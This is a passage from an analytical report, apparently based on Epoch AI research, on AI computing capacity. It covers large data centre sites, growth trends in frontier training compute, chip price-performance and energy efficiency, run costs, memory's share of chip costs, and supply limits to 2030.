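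Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, is building a campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 160 exaflops in 8-bit formats, and uses 170 MW of power. It contains about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Three buildings with the dense cooling that AI chips need were running by August 2026, and two more would bring the campus to 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. In early November, Epoch AI put Horinger at seven per cent of Colossus 2, but Colossus 2 has since grown, lowering that share to between five and six per cent.

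Horinger provides about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and Colossus 2 provides nearly 1,200. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish press account of Epoch AI's research, concludes that China's bottleneck is chips, while the West's is electricity. The site estimates are consistent with this, since better chips would more than double Horinger's capacity with the same power.

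These estimates are less reliable than the American ones. For Horinger, analysts measured the cooling towers on satellite images, calculated how much heat the towers could remove, and combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI cut its figure for Huawei's other big campus, at Wuhu, from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000 after changing its view of which chips the campus contained. Epoch AI also concentrates on the United States and may have missed a large site elsewhere.

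New projects should raise the Chinese numbers, but probably not enough to close the gap soon. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of open models, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Epoch AI's projections for Horinger imply that each chip equals about half an H100, so the DeepSeek site would have roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents.

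### How much of a site goes into one model?

A training run that used all of Colossus 2 for 95 days at one-third utilisation, as GPT-4's run reportedly did with its chips, would take about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, or around 190 times GPT-4's training compute. No developer can currently do this, because SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and with Cursor, which makes a coding tool.

Many large sites are owned by one company and used by another. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026). Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed an agreement in May 2026 for the entire capacity of Colossus 1, so a machine that held the world record in early 2025 now serves a competitor of the company that built it. Adding up a developer's computing power therefore requires tracking its rental contracts, because a list of site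 owners can mislead.

A site can also contain several separate machines. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are within roughly ten kilometres of each other, even if no network connects them. In September 2025, *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) described Colossus 1 as the largest fully operational "single-coherent cluster" outside Google, meaning one that can work as a single machine. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle had been the larger site since June. Developers can also connect several sites for one training run, as OpenAI reportedly did for GPT-4.5, so the largest site is not a strict upper limit on training compute.

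Companies use much of the capacity at these sites for experiments and inference rather than final training runs. Inference for a service with millions of users needs computing power all day.

Pilz and colleagues calculated the peak speed that the largest training runs required, assuming 40 per cent utilisation. From 2019 to 2025, the largest company machines consistently had about ten times that speed. The required speed grew by a factor of 3.4 a year and the speed of the machines by a factor of 3.0, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even if it is real, the requirement would take about 18 years to catch up with the machines at those rates.

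## How fast has the compute used to train models grown?

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and rising about 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). It has grown faster than the speed of the machines, partly because training runs have also become longer. Other estimates range from less than twofold to more than tenfold a year, mostly because researchers counted different models and years.

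### Estimates since 2018

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), usually cited as "AI and Compute", estimated the training compute of 15 well-known systems. It found a 300,000-fold increase between AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Compute had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown roughly tenfold a year. Chips had improved, but OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. The hardware for the largest runs still cost only a few million dollars, so OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years.

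Alex Lyzhov pointed out in 2021 that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) used a dataset of 123 systems going back to 1952 to explain why growth looked fast before AlphaGo Zero and slow after it. Until about 2010, training compute doubled every 21 months, roughly the pace at which chips improved. It then doubled about every six months as deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, became common. In late 2015, a few large companies began to train systems with 10 to 100 times as much compute as others of the time, and the compute used for these large-scale systems doubled only every ten months. Growth from 2012 to AlphaGo Zero looks very steep because it compares ordinary systems with a large-scale one, while growth from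 AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3 looks nearly flat because both were large-scale.

The grouping is the weak point, because Sevilla and colleagues picked the large-scale models by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical rule. They also acknowledged that the slower growth among these models might be noise, because there were only 16.

Epoch AI repeated the analysis in 2024 with three times as many estimates and a simpler definition of a frontier model: one of the ten largest by training compute when it comes out. Growth in frontier training compute had slowed to about 4.2-fold a year after 2018, or 3.3-fold with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master included. Training compute for language models had grown 9.5-fold a year since 2017, but it had started far below that of the largest systems in other fields. After language models caught up in mid-2020, compute for the largest of them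 grew 5.0-fold a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 3.1 to 7.3. Epoch AI has since narrowed that interval to 4–6.

| Source | Models and period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 well-known systems, 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months | about 10x |
| Sevilla and colleagues | all milestone systems, 1952 to 2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5x |
| Sevilla and colleagues | regular-scale systems, 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3x |
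| Sevilla and colleagues | large-scale systems, late 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3x |
| Epoch AI | all notable models, 2010 to May 2024 | 5.9 months | 4.1x |
| Epoch AI | frontier language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5x |

Epoch AI checked its growth estimates by extrapolating from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020, to GPT-4's release in March 2023. Growth of fourfold a year gives 1 × 10^25 FLOP and fivefold gives 3 × 10^25, and the estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 lies between them. But the data behind those rates included GPT-4. Using only models from before GPT-3, the rate would have been 3.2-fold a year for all notable models or 6.9-fold a year for the frontier, which would have put GPT-4 between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP. A forecaster in 2020 with good data could therefore have been wrong by a factor of three in either direction when extrapolating less than three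 years ahead.

### How good are the individual estimates?

Many models have no estimate of training compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts 70 notable new models in 2023, of which 44 had one.

Estimates of training compute are fairly reliable when a developer publishes enough detail. OpenAI estimated AlexNet's in two ways. Its developers had trained it for five to six days on two GPUs, which at one-third utilisation comes to 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP. Counting the operations in the network over 90 passes through 1.2 million images gives 4.7 × 10^17. OpenAI did not expect such close agreement in general and aimed only to be within a factor of two or three.

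Epoch AI estimates a closed model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known compute and finds the compute at which the curve matches the closed model's score. It then takes the median across benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch left out one model with known compute at a time and estimated its compute. It estimated 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which actually used 3.8 × 10^25, and 4.6 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V2, which used 1.0 × 10^24. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.0.

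This method overestimates the training compute of recent models, because better algorithms raise scores without extra compute. It also fails for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, because part of their score comes from inference compute. Epoch therefore gives no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it thinks all three were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

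Two methods give very different estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Benchmark scores suggest 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, three times GPT-4's compute. But Epoch AI also estimated, from satellite images and reports, that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At one-third utilisation in FP16, that comes to between 1.0 × 10^26 and 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP, with a midpoint near 2.2 × 10^26. The benchmark-based estimate is probably lower because GPT-4.5 scored worse than models of its size usually do.

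### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Epoch AI broke down the growth in training compute since 2018, using models that ranked in the top ten by compute at release. The number of chips per run grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of runs by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for about 40 per cent of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for about a quarter. Among the five largest models, extra chips account for nearly half. Utilisation grew by a factor of perhaps 1.1 a year, but Epoch left it out because only 22 models had data on it.

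The three factors multiply to 3.65, a little less than the 4.17 that Epoch AI measured directly, because the missing data differ from model to model. Epoch calculates that most of the growth in training compute since 2010 has come from higher spending, and that better hardware has contributed less.

Longer training runs can't keep contributing to compute growth for long. Epoch AI estimates from 38 frontier language models released since 2020 that run length has grown about 1.4-fold a year (90 per cent interval 1.3 to 1.5). It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer gives up too much by starting so early.

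Suppose a developer wants the best model it can have by a fixed date, with a fixed budget for chips. If it starts early, it trains for longer but with today's algorithms and chips. If it waits, it trains for less time, and each day of training is worth more. Let L be the length of the run in years and g the continuous rate at which algorithms and chips improve. The effective compute of a run that ends on the chosen date is then proportional to

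L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch assumes that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given performance threefold a year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much per dollar each year. So g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and L = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. That is Epoch's central estimate, and its 90 per cent interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The best length for a training run depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve. If they improved only twofold a year, it would be about a year, and at sixfold it would be under six months. Effective compute also falls slowly on either side of the best length. A 12-month run would reach 94 per cent of the maximum, and a 4.3-month run would reach 82 per cent. Developers who have other uses for their chips therefore have good reason to stop well before the calculated 8.6 months, so the practical limit may be shorter.

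If frontier training runs keep getting 1.4 times longer each year, they will reach 8.6 months around May 2027, though Epoch's interval for that date runs from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, and after three years the largest run would be 2.7 times smaller than on the old trend. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster, for example by connecting more data centres, but they would need to expand their computing power fivefold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

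### The largest known runs, and why GPT-5 was smaller

The table compares the largest published estimates with fivefold annual growth from GPT-4's release in March 2023. All the estimates come from Epoch AI except the larger figure for GPT-4.5, which follows from Epoch's chip count and run length, as explained above.

| Model | Release | Estimated FLOP | Fivefold trend from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
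| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 6.8 × 10^25 |
| Grok 3 (xAI, now SpaceXAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.7 × 10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 or about 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.9 × 10^26 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 7.1 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 (xAI, now SpaceXAI) | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | 8.8 × 10^26 |

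Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch's data trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its compute was almost exactly on the trend. Epoch rates its estimate for Grok 3 as high-precision. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative and based on comparisons with smaller Claude models.

The fivefold trend describes the largest training runs, which did not always produce the best models. Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute.

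Earlier GPT generations each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, would have used more than 10^27 FLOP if it had followed that pattern, but it probably used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch's explanation is that post-training, the later stages of training, had become a better use of extra compute. Until 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found reinforcement learning methods that made post-training far more productive. Epoch estimates that a model trained this way could match the performance of an older one with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a developer could get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million, while still spending $2 million on post-training.

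OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. That would have required more training data for those methods and more experiments, each slower and more expensive on a larger model. Epoch thinks OpenAI had no time for this, because Anthropic's models were ahead in coding and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023.

The saving was temporary. Post-training compute started at about one per cent of the total and, by one estimate that Epoch cites, was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate it would equal pretraining compute after eight months, and after that each further increase would take about as much compute as scaling up a whole run. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

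A shortage of chips also held developers back. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for about three months. Committing that many to one run "would be pretty irresponsible", he told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, since OpenAI also had customers to serve and experiments to run. He did not expect a new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

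### What is known about the models of 2026

The developers of the leading closed models have stopped publishing compute figures, and there seem to be no documented outside estimates for their 2026 models. Epoch's 2026 summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. In 2025, Epoch projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, or between 10 and 80 in its more extreme scenarios, but developers disclose too little for anyone to check this.

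GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, comes closest to being documented. OpenAI called it the company's largest training run and said it used more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) reports that they were NVIDIA Grace Blackwell chips. Each GPU in the GB200, the first Grace Blackwell model, equals about 2.5 H100s, so 100,000 of them running for 90 days at one-third utilisation would do 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in FP8 or half as much in FP16. That is 1.3 to 2.6 times Grok 4's compute. The run length and utilisation are assumptions, and OpenAI gave only a minimum number of chips, so the true figure could be several times higher.

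People on internet forums have guessed that Anthropic used about 10^27 FLOP to train Claude Mythos, a 2026 model. They reason that by late 2025 Anthropic had enough chips to devote the equivalent of 200,000 H100s to one run for three months. Their guess is based on what Anthropic could have done, not on evidence of how it trained the model.

### How laboratories divide their compute

Final training runs take up a small part of a laboratory's compute. Epoch AI used leaked financial figures to estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development (R&D) in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. At $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour, GPT-4.5's final run would have cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, with a midpoint near $400 million, or about eight per cent of the R&D total. The rest of the R&D spending covered other models, research and the trial runs that developers use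 to settle a design before a large run.

Epoch AI compiled similar figures for Anthropic and for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their accounts when they went public in January 2026.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
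| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The Chinese figures are the most reliable. OpenAI's figures come from documents shown to investors before the year ended, and they probably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch derived Anthropic's inference spending from a reported gross margin of 40 per cent on $4.5 billion of revenue.

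This division lets a laboratory's total compute and its largest run grow at different rates for a while. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold in a year, from 384,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025. The 100,000 chips behind Astra would have been roughly 15 per cent of that fleet. A laboratory could therefore make its largest run several times larger without buying more chips, by taking compute from experiments and customers.

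### Could the largest site keep up with the trend?

If training compute grew fivefold a year from GPT-4, a run would reach 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP by early September 2026, about 270 times GPT-4's compute. A simple test is to compare this with the compute that Colossus 2, the largest known site, could supply by training one model for 90 days at one-third utilisation.

| Date | Fivefold trend from GPT-4 | Colossus 2, H100-equivalents | 90 days in FP16 | 90 days in FP8 |
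|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early September 2026 | 5.6 × 10^27 | 1.11 million (June figure) | 2.9 × 10^27 | 5.7 × 10^27 |
| End of November 2026 | 8.3 × 10^27 | 1.475 million | 3.8 × 10^27 | 7.6 × 10^27 |

In FP16, the format used for the GPT-4 estimate, the site would reach about half of the trend in September and slightly less than half in November. In FP8 it would roughly keep up, but partly because this counts less precise operations as equal to FP16 ones. A longer run would also close the gap, since 8.6 months on the June hardware would yield 8.3 × 10^27 FLOP in FP16.

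The comparison favors Colossus 2 in one respect, because a model released in September would have trained some months earlier, when the largest site had about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Each of the three companies that share the site could also use only part of it, although a developer could compensate by linking several sites.

The test gives little evidence on whether growth has already slowed, because the trend itself is so uncertain. At fourfold a year, the lower end of Epoch's interval, the September figure would be 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP, which Colossus 2 could reach in FP16. At sixfold it would be 1.1 × 10^28. The test does show that a run on the trend would now occupy about 2.2 million H100s for 90 days in FP16, more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. It seems unlikely that any developer had finished such a run by September, and the little OpenAI has disclosed about Astra also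 suggests this.

The supply of chips is also growing more slowly than the trend requires. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's stock of AI chips has grown at that rate from 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, a training run that kept to the trend in September would have needed about 8 per cent of the stock. Once runs stop getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would double that share every year, and a 90-day run in FP16 would need every AI chip in the world by about 2030. Using FP8 would delay that by a year, and runs of 8.6 months would delay it by about a year and a half.

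## How quickly does AI hardware get cheaper and more efficient?

Leading AI chips deliver about 30 per cent more computing speed per dollar each year, and about 34 per cent more per watt. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year, so most of that growth has to come from higher spending.

### Speed per dollar

The 30 per cent figure is the historical rate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). To compare leading chips fairly, Epoch AI divides the price of a complete eight-GPU server by eight and corrects for inflation, so the price includes the links between chips. An earlier Epoch AI study found that FP16 speed per dollar doubled every 2.3 years, or grew 35 per cent a year. For top GPUs it doubled every 2.95 years, or grew 26 per cent a year. The leading machines that Pilz and colleagues studied became 2.5 times as fast and 1.9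 times as expensive each year, which implies that speed per dollar grew 32 per cent a year.

A newer series gives a higher rate. Epoch AI added up the performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 and divided it by what buyers spent on them, in constant dollars. Performance per dollar grew 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66. The rate was 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, when buyers were mostly choosing H100s, and then rose to roughly a doubling every year as they switched to Blackwell, NVIDIA's next generation. The data cover only one such switch, so a longer series could give quite a different average.

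Part of the 49 per cent also depends on the number format. Epoch multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the format, so a chip that runs twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16 gets the same score in both. The GB300, a later Blackwell chip, does 5 petaflop/s in FP8 but 15 in a four-bit format. It therefore scores 1.5 times as high as the GB200, the earlier Blackwell chip, although the two are equally fast in FP8 and FP16. By the end of 2025 the GB300 accounted for more than half of spending. Performance per dollar grew about 40 per cent a year between the first and last quarters of the series, or about 31 per cent if the GB300 is scored in FP8. So 30 per cent looks like the safer figure for training, which mostly uses 8-bit and 16-bit formats.

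### Speed per watt

Pilz and colleagues found that dense FP16 speed per watt in leading AI supercomputers grew 1.34-fold a year from 2019 to 2025 (90 per cent interval: 1.25 to 1.43). They divided peak speed by the power of the whole data centre, including cooling, and estimated the power where owners had not reported it. At that rate, the same computing speed needs about 25 per cent less power each year.

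Nearly all of the improvement in energy efficiency came from new chips. Better cooling and power conversion added less than 5 per cent a year, because most of the electricity entering an AI data centre already reaches the computers. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* gives the rate for chips alone, which is somewhat faster than the rate for whole sites.

### Where the gains come from

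Rahman estimated in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that the FP16 speed of AI chips grew 36 per cent a year. Epoch AI estimates that raw operations per second grew only about 20 per cent a year, with specialised circuits and lower-precision formats adding the rest.

Smaller transistors fit more circuits into the same area and use less energy each time they switch. Specialised units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores, multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which is most of the work in a neural network. Shorter number formats need smaller circuits and less memory traffic per operation. Larger packages put more silicon into one product. Blackwell relied heavily on larger packaging because its manufacturing process was only slightly better than the H100's. NVIDIA joined two large dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits, so that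 they work as one GPU.

The table compares four generations of NVIDIA chips. The prices follow from Epoch AI's estimates and cover the chip on its module but not the rest of the server. The memory speeds of the H100 and Blackwell match those in SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*.

| Chip | Dense FP16, teraflop/s | Power, watts | FP16 teraflop/s per watt | Memory bandwidth, terabytes/s | Price |
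|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 400 | 0.8 | 2.0 | about $12,000 in 2023 |
| H100 (2022) | 990 | 700 | 1.4 | 3.35 | $30,000 in 2023, $26,000 in 2025 |
| GB200, Blackwell (2024) | 2,500 | 1,200 | 2.1 | 8 | about $37,000 |
| VR200, Rubin (2026) | 50,000 in a four-bit format | – | – | 22 | – |

The GB200 has 2.5 times the H100's FP16 speed but costs only 1.4 times as much as an H100 did in 2025. Its speed per watt is 1.5 times the H100's after about two years. That improvement is slower than Rahman's trend and fits with a chip that grew mainly by adding silicon. Rubin moves to a smaller, 3-nanometre process, according to Epoch AI. NVIDIA advertises a speed of 50 petaflop/s for Rubin, but this is hard to compare with the other rows because it applies only to four-bit numbers.

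### How fast spending has to grow

A run's training compute depends on the price of the machine it occupies, the FLOP/s that each dollar buys, the length of the run and the utilisation. If utilisation stays the same, the growth rates of the other three multiply to give the growth in training compute:

5 = growth in machine price × 1.3 × 1.4

Price-performance improves about 1.3-fold a year, and frontier training runs get about 1.4 times longer each year. For training compute to grow fivefold a year, the machine price must therefore grow 5 ÷ (1.3 × 1.4), or about 2.7-fold a year. Once runs reach their practical limit of about nine months, the machine price must grow 5 ÷ 1.3, or about 3.8-fold a year.

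| Growth in training compute | Price-performance | Machine price, if runs lengthen 1.4x a year | Machine price, if runs stop lengthening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 1.3x | 2.2x | 3.1x |
| 5x | 1.3x | 2.7x | 3.8x |
| 5x | 1.49x | 2.4x | 3.4x |
| 6x | 1.3x | 3.3x | 4.6x |

Even at the faster price-performance rate of 49 per cent, spending would have to more than double every year.

The 2.7 figure applies to the price of the machine, not the cost of the run. A longer run uses the machine for more hours, which have to be paid for through rent or depreciation. The cost of a run on the fivefold trend therefore has to grow about 3.8-fold a year whether or not runs get longer. Longer runs reduce only the number of chips that have to be owned or rented at once.

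The same calculation applies to electricity. With efficiency improving 1.34-fold a year, the power a run draws must grow about 2.7-fold a year while runs are getting longer, and 3.7-fold a year once they stop. The power of the leading machines has only doubled each year. The largest runs could grow faster than the machines for a while because they had been using only a small part of each machine's capacity.

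### What a one-gigawatt data centre costs

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre in the United States costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. The gigawatt is the power used by the computing equipment, and cooling and other losses add about 14 per cent. Servers make up 60 per cent of the total cost of ownership, which spreads construction and hardware costs over their useful lives and adds running costs.

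Epoch AI puts that total at about $8.5 billion a year, assuming the site is full of GB200 servers and takes all its power from the grid. The result depends mostly on how long the hardware stays useful. The annual cost would be about $13 billion if companies replaced the hardware after three years, and about $7 billion if it lasted seven.

A one-gigawatt site would spend about $590 million a year on electricity, or 7 per cent of its total annual cost, at Epoch's assumed price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and with the equipment drawing 71 per cent of its rated power on average. More efficient chips therefore save little money directly, but they fit more computing into a site whose power supply is fixed.

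Estimates of cost per gigawatt for real sites depend on whether they count only server power or the site's total power. For the large sites it tracks, Epoch AI gave a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion was for computing hardware. Measured against total site power, the full cost was closer to $30 billion per gigawatt. Amazon's New Carlisle site was a little above that, having cost about $35 billion when it had 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI.

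### What a frontier training run costs

Most published estimates of training costs are now out of date. An early outside estimate for GPT-4 was $40 million, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it had cost more than $100 million. The two figures may cover different things, since an estimate based on chip time leaves out salaries, failed runs and experiments. In 2024 Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training frontier models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90 per cent interval 2.0 to 2.9) and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued.

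Pilz and colleagues noted that this rate is faster than the 1.9-fold growth in the price of the leading machines. They attributed the difference to longer runs and to research staff taking a growing share of the cost. The rate is slower than the 3.8-fold growth calculated above, partly because training compute grew more slowly over the longer period.

The midpoint estimate for GPT-4.5's final run was about $400 million. The cost model for a one-gigawatt site gives a rough minimum for GPT-6 Astra. A rack of 72 GB200s draws about 130 kilowatts, so Astra's 100,000 GPUs would need about 180 megawatts. At $8.5 million per megawatt a year, an assumed 90-day run would cost about $380 million. The real cost was probably higher, because 100,000 is only a minimum chip count and a company that rents its chips also pays the owner's profit.

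On the same assumptions, a run that had kept to the fivefold trend until September 2026 would have needed about 860,000 GB200s in FP16 and cost about $3.3 billion, or half that in FP8. The 100,000 GPUs in the Astra calculation would occupy about $7 billion worth of data centre. If training compute grew fivefold a year from there, and whole sites became cheaper as fast as chips do, the machine for a 90-day run three years later would cost about $390 billion. If runs kept lengthening, they would reach about eight months by then, close to the practical limit, and the machine would cost about $140 billion.

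### Memory's growing share of the cost

AI chips keep most of their working data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor in the same package. Epoch AI estimated what NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon paid for the parts of their AI chips in each quarter. Memory's share of this spending rose from 52 per cent at the start of 2024 to 63 per cent at the end of 2025. The latest share lies between 60 and 67 per cent if only the price of memory is uncertain, and could be from 54 to 73 per cent if the cost estimates for every component are at the extremes of their ranges. The dies that do the arithmetic made up about 13 per cent, and the advanced packaging that joins them to the memory made up 15 per cent.

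Spending on AI chip components grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025 by Epoch AI's count, which excludes servers, networks and buildings. Memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, according to the price series described earlier, so components made up roughly a quarter of the price. Much of the rest is profit, especially NVIDIA's. Google's and Amazon's own chips look far cheaper per FLOP/s in that series, partly because Epoch AI prices them at what the two companies pay their manufacturers. If competition reduced NVIDIA's margin, price-performance could improve for a while without better technology.

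### Why FLOP/s per dollar can mislead

Memory speed often limits inference, because for each token a chip reads the model's active parameters and a stored record of the conversation so far, known as the key-value cache. NVIDIA's H200, for example, has the same processor as the H100 and offers no more FLOP/s per dollar, but it has 4.8 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth instead of 3.35, and 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. According to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from a venture capital firm, the H200 generated up to 1.9 times as many tokens as the H100 from a 70-billion-parameter model.

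Older data suggested that memory bandwidth would fall further behind computing speed. According to a summary in the Longterm Wiki, computing speed doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth only every 4.1 years, a gap engineers call the memory wall. From the A100 to the H100, FP16 speed grew 3.2-fold and bandwidth 1.6-fold. From the H100 to Blackwell, both grew about 2.5-fold, so the gap stopped widening for one generation, but memory made up a larger share of the cost.

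Links between chips also affect speed, because the largest models do not fit on one chip. NVIDIA's H200 servers connect eight GPUs at full speed, while its GB300 racks connect 72, which reduces the time needed to pass results between chips when a model is spread over many of them.

Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an Inference Performance Index for Epoch AI that estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when it runs agents, which are models that carry out long, multi-step tasks. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian press account, each request in the standard workload has 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new tokens to process. On this index, a GB300 scores eight times as high as an H200, though its peak FP8 speed is only 2.5 times as high.

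Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to all AI chips sold. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, their total capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold, while their peak FP8 speed grew 2.6-fold. The 90 per cent interval for the 4.6 figure, 4.2 to 5.1, covers only uncertainty about which chips companies sold. The index estimates what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch tested it on Kimi K3, an open model, a GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput.

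The gains should also slow down. Rubin scores 2.2 times as high as a GB300 on the index, although its advertised four-bit speed is 3.3 times as high. A single index also can't describe every workload, since *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) found that agents vary widely in the memory and bandwidth they need per operation. NVIDIA claims that its GB300 racks serve up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s, but that is its best case for one model at one speed requirement, with much shorter inputs than Li assumed.

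The index measures inference, but it is also relevant to training, because generating attempts during reinforcement learning depends on memory in the same way. As developers use more of their training compute for reinforcement learning, peak FLOP/s becomes a worse measure of what a dollar buys.

Hardware prices also differ from what many developers pay, because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30 per cent that year, most likely because of demand from those two companies. After such a rise, a developer renting the same kind of chip would pay 6.5 times as much for five times the compute. Newer chips would lower that figure, but only as far as their owners passed on the savings. Epoch AI also expects demand to keep pushing up the price of access to the best models.

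Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 suggests how much a developer in a hurry will pay for compute. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the site's roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of Colossus 2. If the full amount were for Colossus 1 alone, the price would be $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, about twice the top of the $1.50 to $3 range used in the GPT-4.5 estimate. The true price is lower by an unknown amount because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but Epoch still suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium.

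## Can power, chips, memory and data be supplied fast enough?

Supply can probably support a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. It is unlikely to support fivefold annual growth in training compute for long after that, because the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

The figure of 2 × 10^29 comes from Epoch AI's 2024 study of whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI considered four limits: electricity, chip production, training data, and delays in passing results between chips. For each limit, it estimated the supply that one developer could get by 2030 and the largest training run that supply would allow. It assumed that a run lasts two to nine months and that the best-supplied developer gets 10 to 40 per cent of the power and chips available for AI.

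| Limit | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
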